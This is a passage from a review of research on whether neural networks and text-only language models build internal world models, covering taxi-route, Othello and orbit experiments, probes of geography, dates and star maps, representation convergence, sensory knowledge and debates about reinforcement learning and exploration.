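| Score for treating the same place alike | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced at random | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

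The shortest routes average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns puts at least one detour in about a third of rides. The first network's success rate fell by 30 points, which suggests that it rarely recovered from even one detour.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

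Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion about it. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activity at least 90% of the time. They also tested the effect of editing the taxi's location in the network's activity. In one test, the taxi was one move from its destination, and they replaced its location with another intersection one move away in a different direction. The network chose the right move for the new location in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The network also represented the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

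Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's failures to how it stores locations. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a much smaller space. When the signal for the taxi's true location is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happened mostly when the taxi was on a long ride and still far from its destination, a situation that is very rare in the training data. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so confusing two of them often causes no immediate error.

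When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location throughout each ride, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success on severe detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. So errors in tracking the taxi's location explain most of the illegal turns on ordinary rides but a smaller share of the failures on detours.

Their defence applies only to networks trained on random walks, so the original criticism still holds for the network trained on shortest routes. In that network, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and it completed none of the severe detours.

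### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also explains much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly.

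They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented these quantities should have learned the forces easily, but its predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsense such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and a different formula for each sample of solar systems. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

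The test was harder than it sounds, partly because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's laws fit the data as well as Newton's theory did. A light planet's mass also barely affects its orbit, so positions alone reveal little about m₁, which the comparison program received directly. Neither difficulty explains why the implied law changed from sample to sample.

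In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. An untrained network represents neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. The trained network had learned their order only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

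Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves, with some random noise added so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's theory needs only two, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A body that moved from 10 to 12 would next reach 14 if no force acted on it, but gravity changes where it ends up. A network that could use only two positions represented this force with a fit of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. With 100 positions, the network learned Kepler's theory instead, representing the force with a fit of only about 0.9 but the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with a fit of 0.998.

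The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, since fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction alone therefore did not favor Newton's law. The researchers got the network to learn that law by restricting its input, and they knew in advance which restriction would help. They also used probes rather than repeating the test on new tasks. Their result shows that a network of this type can represent forces, but not that it would learn gravity unaided or apply it to a new problem.

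Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained networks briefly on some labelled games, and checked whether a network gave the same label to different games that had reached the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 after learning to predict Othello moves, and 0.71 without that training. When they trained networks to report the board, even the incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the real one, so the networks seem to group boards by which moves are legal next. However, these networks chose legal moves only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the network of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, so they may have represented the board less accurately to begin with.

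### Why the results differ

The variety of the training data seems to matter most. Vafa and colleagues also applied their 2024 tests to the two original Othello networks. On the test of whether a network treats different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When 10% of moves were replaced at random, the random-game network completed 97% of its games legally, compared with 5% for the championship network. Expert games and shortest routes cover a small part of the possible positions and seldom include examples of how to continue after a mistake.

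The random data sets were also larger, but size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The network trained on routes with varying traffic had 14 times as much data as the one trained on shortest routes and did no better. It also had as many parameters as the network trained on random walks. A larger network does not always help, either. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller network trained on random walks completed 77.5% of severe detours, compared with 63.1% for the larger one.

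This partly supports the idea that competence comes from exploring an environment, because the most coherent world models came from training on sequences that wandered widely. But a program generated those sequences, and the networks only learned from the record. None of these experiments tested whether the networks would have learned more by choosing their own moves.

The researchers also set different standards. Editing a network's activity can show that it has and uses a representation, but the representation may still fail under unusual conditions. The taxi test requires much more reliability. If a network rejected 2% of valid continuations, independently of one another, it would fail about 45% of pairs, because each pair has 30 chances to go wrong. In all 94 failed pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network had correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection.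 The orbit test measures whether a network draws on a representation when it learns something new. The networks did worst on this test, which is closer to what people expect of general intelligence.

### From toy worlds to ordinary text

The Othello and robot experiments refute the claim that training on form alone can produce only a list of surface patterns, but they do not show how often training on ordinary text produces anything better. An Othello game follows fixed rules, and the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas writers leave things out, make mistakes and contradict one another. A random game is also more like a random walk than like most writing, which people produce for a purpose, much as taxi drivers take sensible routes.

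A language model also has to predict text about millions of subjects, while the Othello network could devote all its parameters to one game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems will have only what they call local world models, which work for some kinds of input but not others. But ordinary text contains useful information that these networks never had. The Othello network had to infer the rules from moves, while a language model may have read them, along with many people's explanations of why a move is good.

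Vafa and colleagues tested some language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. They then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and tested whether it judged the same further clues to be possible under both. It scored only 0.21. A version of Qwen 1.5 scored highest, at 0.53, and solved 98% of the puzzles. These models are now old, and one inconsistent answer among five further clues was enough to fail. Still, nobody could have detected the inconsistency from a high score on the puzzles alone.

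## Measurements of what text-only models represent of the physical world

Researchers have compared the internal activity of models trained on ordinary text with independent measurements of things that such text describes. These measurements include the coordinates of cities, the dates when historical figures died, and psychologists' charts of how similar different colours look to people.

### Colours and directions

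In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether models trained only on text represent two colour words as similar when the colours look similar. They used 18 common English colour names and took the colours from a study in which 51 people named each of 330 samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look.

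They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

A comparison counts as an agreement if, for example, the model's activity for "red" is more like its activity for "orange" than for "blue", and people also see red as more like orange than blue. BERT, an early model that learns by filling in missing words, scored 0.24 when the colour names appeared in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red". This score means it agreed with human vision on about 62% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

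FastText, a much simpler method, did about as well, scoring 0.23. It gives each word a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Abdou and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate each sample's position in the colour space, and subtracted its score on shuffled colours. On this measure, BERT scored 0.76 and fastText 0.72. On these figures, most of the colour information was already available from which words occur together, although Abdou and colleagues describe the advantage of large models as marked.

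Two other early studies tested models' behaviour instead of probing their internal representations. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick examined whether models could learn words for directions and colours from a few examples. According to *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), the study showed that text-only models can generalise spatial concepts and reason about navigation with words like "left" and "right". This fits the earlier analogy of a map that needs only a compass bearing. In 2024, Marjieh and colleagues asked language models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and tastes, and found that the models' answers correlated with people's.

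### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2. They gave the model one name at a time, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra", and recorded its activity at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to estimate where each place is, or when each person died or each work appeared, and tested the probes on names they had held back. They report the results as R²:

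R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe that always guessed the average latitude would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

| What the probe estimated | Number of names | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
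| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Some of this success comes from the names. About a quarter of the places worldwide came with a state or province, so the model received strings like "Iowa's Dallas County". *How High Is 0.6?* tests how well a predictor does from short sequences of letters in the name, without a language model. The predictor scored 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. The larger Llama-2 clearly beats it for the world and the United States. For New York, Llama-2's score of 0.36 is within the margin of error of the predictor's, so it isn't evidence that the model represents a map of the city.

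Gurnee and Tegmark also considered that the model might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn from its training examples where each country is and put every place at its country's centre, so the geography would be in the probe rather than the model. To check, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place in a missing country, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. The larger model scored 0.07 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.16 when it had not. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own arrangement of places, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude.

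None of this shows that the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons in Llama-2 whose activity tracked dates. They fixed one neuron's activity at a series of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. This is only three examples, but the evidence comes from a part of the model itself, as Quigley and Maynard require.

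### How much word statistics explain

A probe can find geography in a model's activity even if the model has no map, because writing about neighbouring places tends to use similar words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used fixed word vectors to rerun Gurnee and Tegmark's test for places and historical figures, averaging the vectors when a name had several words. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which depend on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. Unlike averaged word vectors, these article vectors distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

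| Source of the numbers given to the probe | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² | Median error in location | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

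To find the source of the geographic information in the vectors, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were closest to those of places in each direction. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and western places were closer to the names of American universities such as Purdue. A probe can use these associations to estimate longitude, even though the words don't refer to it.

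The article vectors match Llama-2 on dates and Pythia on R² for location. The comparison somewhat favors the vectors, because the researcher specified which article each name referred to, while a language model has to infer it. The vectors' location estimates are also much less precise than Llama-2's, whose median error was 758 km, less than a third of the vectors' median error.

Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country. Always guessing the average position of a place's true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, Llama-2's estimates of latitude correlated at only 0.35 with the true values. When he removed everything in the model's activity that could be predicted from a place's country, R² fell to 0.01 or less.

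That last result is weaker than it looks. If 96% of the variation in latitude lies between countries, then knowing exactly where each place lies within its country could explain only the remaining 4%. Barenholtz also trained a new probe on the activity that remained, and its estimates correlated at 0.55 with latitude within countries. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46. So Llama-2 represents more about location within countries than the original probe detected, and fixed word vectors account for little of it.

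All these methods generalize poorly to places or periods left out of the probe's training. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the probe did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places, whether it used word vectors or Llama-2's activity. Llama-2 did better with dates. When a whole period was left out, its R² was 0.19, compared with −0.27 for the article vectors.

Barenholtz extended the comparison to sensations. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported that the activity of 25 language models distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen description of pain ranks above a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, and averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88. But the vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71 at distinguishing pain from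 intense pleasure, which all 25 models could do.

Dates may also be recoverable from general changes in language. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes an experiment on dated texts, including speeches, in which years, events and people's names were masked. The texts' chronological order still emerged, but the result is preliminary, and changes in grammar over the years may explain it.

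These comparisons weaken the argument that a network must have built a map if a probe can recover one from it, but not the claim that text is a rich environment, since word vectors also come from text. If counting which words occur together is enough to place a city in roughly the right part of the globe, then text contains much geographic information that nobody wrote down as coordinates.

### The night sky

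Few people give coordinates for stars, but many mention which ones are close together. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the sky in seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used the 85 brightest stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name in 25 unfinished sentences, such as "stargazers spot Sirius right beside".

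To keep the probe from fitting 188 positions by chance, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reduced each model's activity to eight numbers, its values along the eight directions in which it varied most. They fitted the probe to all but one of the objects, used it to estimate the position of the remaining one, and repeated this for every object. In six of the seven models, R² at the best layer was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees. A typical constellation is 20 to 30 degrees across.

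They also checked whether the models had copied the layout of a flat star chart. Such a chart has to cut the sky somewhere, so neighboring stars on either side of the cut appear at opposite edges of the page. The models' activity showed no sign of a cut, so their arrangement of the stars is closer to a sphere than to a flat chart.

The test is less demanding than it sounds because leaving out one object leaves its neighbours in. A probe already given Betelgeuse and Rigel only needs the model to associate Orion with them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also kept the kinds of sentence that had given better results. With more general sentences, such as "the temperature of Sirius is", the eight numbers held almost no information about position. The researchers ask whether the map merely reflects which objects writers mention together.

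It is also unclear what the models use this map for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the only model without a clear map, yet it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for coordinates. Other models in the study that reason before answering did about as well. Answers that precise cannot come from a representation with an error of at least 12 degrees, so the models must store the coordinates in some other way.

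### Comparing a text model with a vision model

Instead of training a probe, researchers can compare a text model with a model trained only on images. They need a collection of captioned pictures. The vision model processes the pictures and the text model processes the captions. For each item, they find the k pictures whose activity in the vision model is most similar to that of the item's picture, and the k captions whose activity in the text model is most similar to that of its caption. Then they count how many items are on both lists:

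similarity = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

If k is 10 and the two lists for a picture of a red car on a bridge share two items, that picture contributes 0.2. The comparison does not convert one model's activity into the other's, so it uses no probe that could supply the missing structure. The only link between the models is the researcher's record of which caption belongs to which picture.

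Wang and colleagues used this measure to test whether instructions could make a text model more similar to a vision or sound model. They gave captions to Qwen3 models, which had trained only on text, and asked them to imagine seeing what the caption described, to imagine hearing it, or just to continue. The researchers then averaged each model's activity over the 128 tokens it wrote. Asking the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, to "see" raised its similarity to a vision model and lowered its similarity to a sound model, while asking it to "hear" did the reverse.

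The instruction had this effect only when the model wrote something. When the researchers took the activity straight after the caption, adding the instruction lowered the similarity. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya". With no instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to "see" the caption, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes.

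Adding ten random visual words to a caption lowered the similarity to the vision model, and so did rewriting the model's text without sensory words. These controls make it unlikely that just any visual words would produce the effect, so the model has to supply details that suit the scene, which it could only have learned from text. However, with 256 tokens, either instruction brought the largest model closer to both the vision model and the sound model than a neutral prompt did, so the effect is not entirely specific to one sense.

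Wang and colleagues also tested whether instructing a model to imagine seeing a scene improves its answers. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only their captions. The instruction raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%. This small gain could come from the model reading the caption more closely.

### Whether models converge on one representation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) reported that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in more similar ways. The paper suggested that models are converging on a single statistical model of reality, whatever data they train on. If so, text might eventually teach a model everything that images could.

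The similarity they relied on was already low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave*, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The text model OpenLlama and the vision model DINOv2 scored 0.135, which means they shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give a score of about 0.01.

Koepke and colleagues argue that such a small collection can only reveal coarse agreement. If it contains just a few cars, they will be one another's nearest neighbours in both models because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, a car's nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in the text model may be captions about the same make. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language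 models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, so that the number of neighbours grew with its size, the similarity between text and vision models stayed stable.

Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models were more similar to vision models, but this trend has also weakened among newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that it continued in part when they measured strength by how well a model predicts text or completes everyday scenarios. It did not continue when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the older trend predicted the newer models' similarity to vision models worse than a single average would have.

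Captions leave out much of a picture's detail, so the text model may have lacked information. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having a model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures in 1,000 categories. The similarity between the models rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then stopped rising. The researchers conclude that text and vision models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently, though one of their results fits this poorly. When they correlated the two models' distances between pictures, the agreement across all pictures was 51% to 58% of what two vision models achieve, but within a category it was 77% to 85%. The models therefore seem to share a fair amount of detail about how, say, one dog differs from another.

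Others have questioned how similarity is measured. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 384 pairs of layers to compare, while the same vision model and an 80-layer language model have 960, so a larger model has more chances of a good match by luck. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how high the best match was after they shuffled the captions among the pictures. After the correction, several measures that compare all the distances in a collection no longer showed convergence, but the measure based on nearest neighbours still did.

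You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this result mixes up two differences. The nearest-neighbour measure covers only close items, and it also ignores exact distances. To separate these, they measured agreement on the shortest network of links that connects a whole collection. In the earlier analogy of four towns, this network would link Arden to Belton, Arden to Corley, and Belton to Denby. Larger models agreed more on which items are related, both among near neighbours and across the whole collection.

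When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, agreement fell and the trend with size flattened. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, adjusted for overall scale, and a smaller τ makes the requirement stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, but only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01, which they call moderate. A fall in agreement at that setting is unsurprising, since a 10% error counts as almost total disagreement. The flattening is better evidence, because it suggests that larger models are not getting the distances right to this precision.

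This matters for the earlier suggestion that a model could match text to photographs by structure alone, because if the model has only a rough idea of which towns are neighbours, many arrangements would fit the aerial photograph. Koepke and colleagues note that experiments in matching pictures to words without labels have used small sets of categories, and say the results do not carry over to realistic collections.

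*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that two models can have similar internal structure without either structure being about the world, because both may have picked up the same accidental correlation. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to address how models use their representations in a task.

### Sensory knowledge, with and without images

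Models do worst on sensation and movement. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues compared text-only models' ratings of words with people's. The models came close to people on dimensions that do not involve the senses or the body, but matched them poorly on sensory and motor ones. Wang and colleagues reply that a weak representation in one setting does not rule out a better one in another, since their own models improved when asked to "see". Xie and Alanwar cite a related finding that language models' representations reproduce the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people keep.

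If the cause is a lack of sensory data, training on images should help. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared text-only models with versions of the same models that developers had further trained on images. They wrote 1,400 questions, all in words, that people can answer by imagining the situation. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

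| | Visual questions | Sound, touch, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, text only | 32.6% | 52.4% |
| Vicuna-7B with images | 35.3% | 57.6% |
| Mistral-7B, text only | 31.4% | 71.9% |
| Mistral-7B with images | 35.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, text only | 39.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2-7B with images | 41.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-72B, text only | 52.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2-72B with images | 54.5% | 87.5% |

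Yang and colleagues conclude that images give no clear advantage. All four image-trained versions improved on the visual questions, but only by 1.7 to 4.5 points. The larger text-only Qwen2 scored 13 points higher than the smaller one on the same questions. These models were trained on images late, and mostly on still pictures with captions, so the result does not show what a model could learn from video or from handling objects.

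The results in the right-hand column are harder to reconcile with the view that text cannot convey what the senses supply. The text-only Qwen2-72B nearly matched people on questions such as which fruit has the roughest skin or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Writers often mention that pineapples are rough, but they have little reason to say how strongly a word is connected with touch or with moving the hand, which is what Xu's ratings measure.

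Models had the most trouble with visual questions about shapes, symbols and the body in different positions. For example, if someone cuts the number 3 in half horizontally, the opening of the bottom half faces left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can process images, answered up and compared the shape to the bottom half of a sideways heart. It scored 60% on the visual questions and 92% on the others. People can picture the figure, while a model has to infer the result. The strongest models tested date from 2024, so the scores are not a guide to current systems, but the comparison between text-only and image-trained versions does not require the newest models.

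Yang and colleagues also tested whether models place sensory words closer to a synonym than to an opposite, such as "small" closer to "little" than to "big". Guessing would score 50%. The text-only BERT scored highest overall, at 72%, while a version of it trained with images scored 64%. On visual words alone, BERT scored 70% and the best model was CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions and scored 75%. Learning from images can therefore help with the meaning of visual words, but this seems to depend on how the model is trained.

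In one case, training on written questions had a larger effect than images. After further training on some of the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini's score on others rose from 58% to 79%. It averaged only 67% on shapes, symbols and the body, compared with 91% for people. The same training did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models.

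## Reinforcement learning experiments and the meaning of exploration

In most of the studies described so far, models learned from data that people or programs had already produced. They did not choose actions to find out what would happen. Some researchers consider this kind of exploration the most important thing language models lack.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that a language model learns what people say, not what happens. People have a picture of how the world works, but Sutton does not think a language model gains one by imitating what they write.

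He also said that a language model has no goal, and he regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence. A learner with a goal can judge an action by whether it helped achieve that goal. A language model gets no signal about whether what it said in a conversation was the right thing to say, and an unexpected reply does not change its weights. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton answered that it is not a real one, because predicting tokens does not affect them.

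Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning had given models the goal of solving hard mathematics problems, and that they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

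In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and his former student David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, instead propose agents that keep learning for years, act through more than conversation, and predict the consequences of their own actions. The agents' rewards would come from those consequences. For example, an agent whose cake recipes are scored by an expert who only reads them learns what the expert expects, so it cannot discover a recipe that the expert would wrongly reject. It could discover such a recipe if the reward came from people who baked the cake and reported how it tasted.

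They support this with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world.

The line between what people say and what happens is less clear than Sutton suggests, because text includes reports of experiments and their results, but a model trained only on text cannot check those reports. If everyone who wrote about a subject made the same mistake, training on their text would reward the model for repeating it.

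Silver and Sutton also concede that language models achieved what they call a sweeping level of generality by learning from human data. Earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered Go, poker and several video games, but did not progress from simulations with a precise reward to the open-ended problems of real life. So, on Silver and Sutton's account, breadth came from text. But they say this came with the loss of the ability to discover new knowledge, which AlphaZero showed when it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

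Sutton and Patel disagree about how much of human intelligence comes from other people. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Anyone who agrees with him will not be very impressed by a system that can discuss seal hunting but cannot learn simple physical tasks by trial and error.

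### Whether prediction is reinforcement learning

In a written reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode, or complete attempt, is one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on how well it predicted the true one.

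The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a network picks one token at random according to its own probabilities, and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 otherwise. If the network gives the right token a probability of p, its average reward is p. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises p. Pretraining moves them in the direction that raises ln p, which is the same direction, but the sizes differ:

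slope of p = p × slope of ln p

If the network gives the right token a probability p of 0.10, the average adjustment from trial and error is a tenth as large as the one from pretraining. If p is one in a million, it is a millionth as large. This is because trial and error identifies the right token only when the network happens to pick it, whereas the training text provides it every time. The two procedures become identical if the reward is ln p, but then the reward no longer depends on which token the network picks.

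This difference affects what "exploring" means. A gambler with two slot machines learns only about the machine they play, so they have a reason to try both. In pretraining, the network receives the same correction whatever it would have guessed, so trying an unusual guess would give it no extra information.

Nor does a guess change what comes next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the network expects "Sydney". Training makes "Canberra" more probable, and the network makes its next prediction from the author's sentence, as if it had been right. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out how reinforcement learning differs. There, the model's situation at each step consists of the prompt and everything it has written so far:

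next situation = current situation + the token the model chose

If the model writes "Sydney", it has to continue from there, and its reward may depend on whether it corrects the mistake. It can therefore learn to recover from its own errors.

Patel is right that prediction and reinforcement learning can push the weights in the same direction, but an episode of one token leaves out what Sutton thinks is missing. A network does not explore during pretraining in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone who believes that language models are generally intelligent could reply that learning from an environment is enough, even without exploring it, but they would then need a different definition of general intelligence.

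Reinforcement learning does not always involve much contact with the outside world either. When a model trains on mathematics problems, the only new information it receives is whether its answer was correct, and everything else it processes is text it generated. A model that runs code or searches documents also receives the results.

Patel's stronger argument is that pretraining makes learning from experience possible. A model can learn from a reward only if it sometimes earns one. A network that chose at random among 50,000 tokens would write a particular 20-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so it would never earn a reward. A pretrained model already gets some answers right. Patel compares AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, with AlphaZero, which did not. AlphaZero was the better player, but AlphaGo also became superhuman even though it started from human data.

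Reinforcement learning also gives a model far less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Patel considers this a weakness of current training because animals learn from everything they observe, not just from a reward at the end.

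### Learning about causes from other people's experiments

A learner that only watches may be unable to tell what causes what. Suppose a quantity E is always three times another quantity, D. Perhaps D causes E, or perhaps a third quantity, A, causes both, with D equal to A and E equal to 3A. Both possibilities produce the same observations, so watching for longer does not help. But if someone sets D to 10 by hand, E becomes 30 in the first case and does not change in the second.

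This seems to be a serious limit on learning from text. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, accept the limit but argue that a learner could still acquire a method for finding causes. They ask whether someone could become a scientist by reading about earlier experiments and then carry out new ones successfully. They reason that a learner can copy the habit of changing each quantity in turn and noting what happens. Doing this in a new situation would give it all the information it needs to identify the causes, so in principle it could then use them.

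To test this, Lampinen and colleagues created small systems of five quantities, A to E, with different causal links in each system. An expert program changed each quantity once over five steps, then chose the best action for raising a particular quantity. They trained a network to predict the expert's actions, just as pretraining trains a model to predict tokens. The network never acted during training.

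In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in new systems where D was the main influence on E. The network experimented, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of several simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. It failed when it could only observe the new systems.

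A second experiment had ten quantities, only five of which mattered, and a cue told the network which five. The network learned to experiment on just those, even for combinations it had never seen the expert investigate.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. They report that it could apply strategies for experimenting to new cases when its prompt contained examples along with explanations and reasoning. This result is more relevant to whether models gain broad competence from text alone, because Chinchilla learned from ordinary text rather than a specially prepared record of experiments.

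The five-quantity test gave passive learning favourable conditions, with near-perfect expert behaviour and an unlimited supply of examples. Lampinen and colleagues mention an earlier study by Kosoy and others in which networks trained by imitation did poorly at a causal task, and another type of network did somewhat better only when the researchers forced it to explore. Still, one success is enough to refute the claim that passive training can never teach a system how to explore. But passive training did not reveal the link between D and E, which the network discovered only by acting.

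A model pretrained only on text can explore later without having explored during training, if it has a way to act and see the results.

### Models that stop learning

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in how neural networks use language, and estimates that fluent language is 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He does not explain how he arrived at this figure, and it is best read as his view that most of the work remains.

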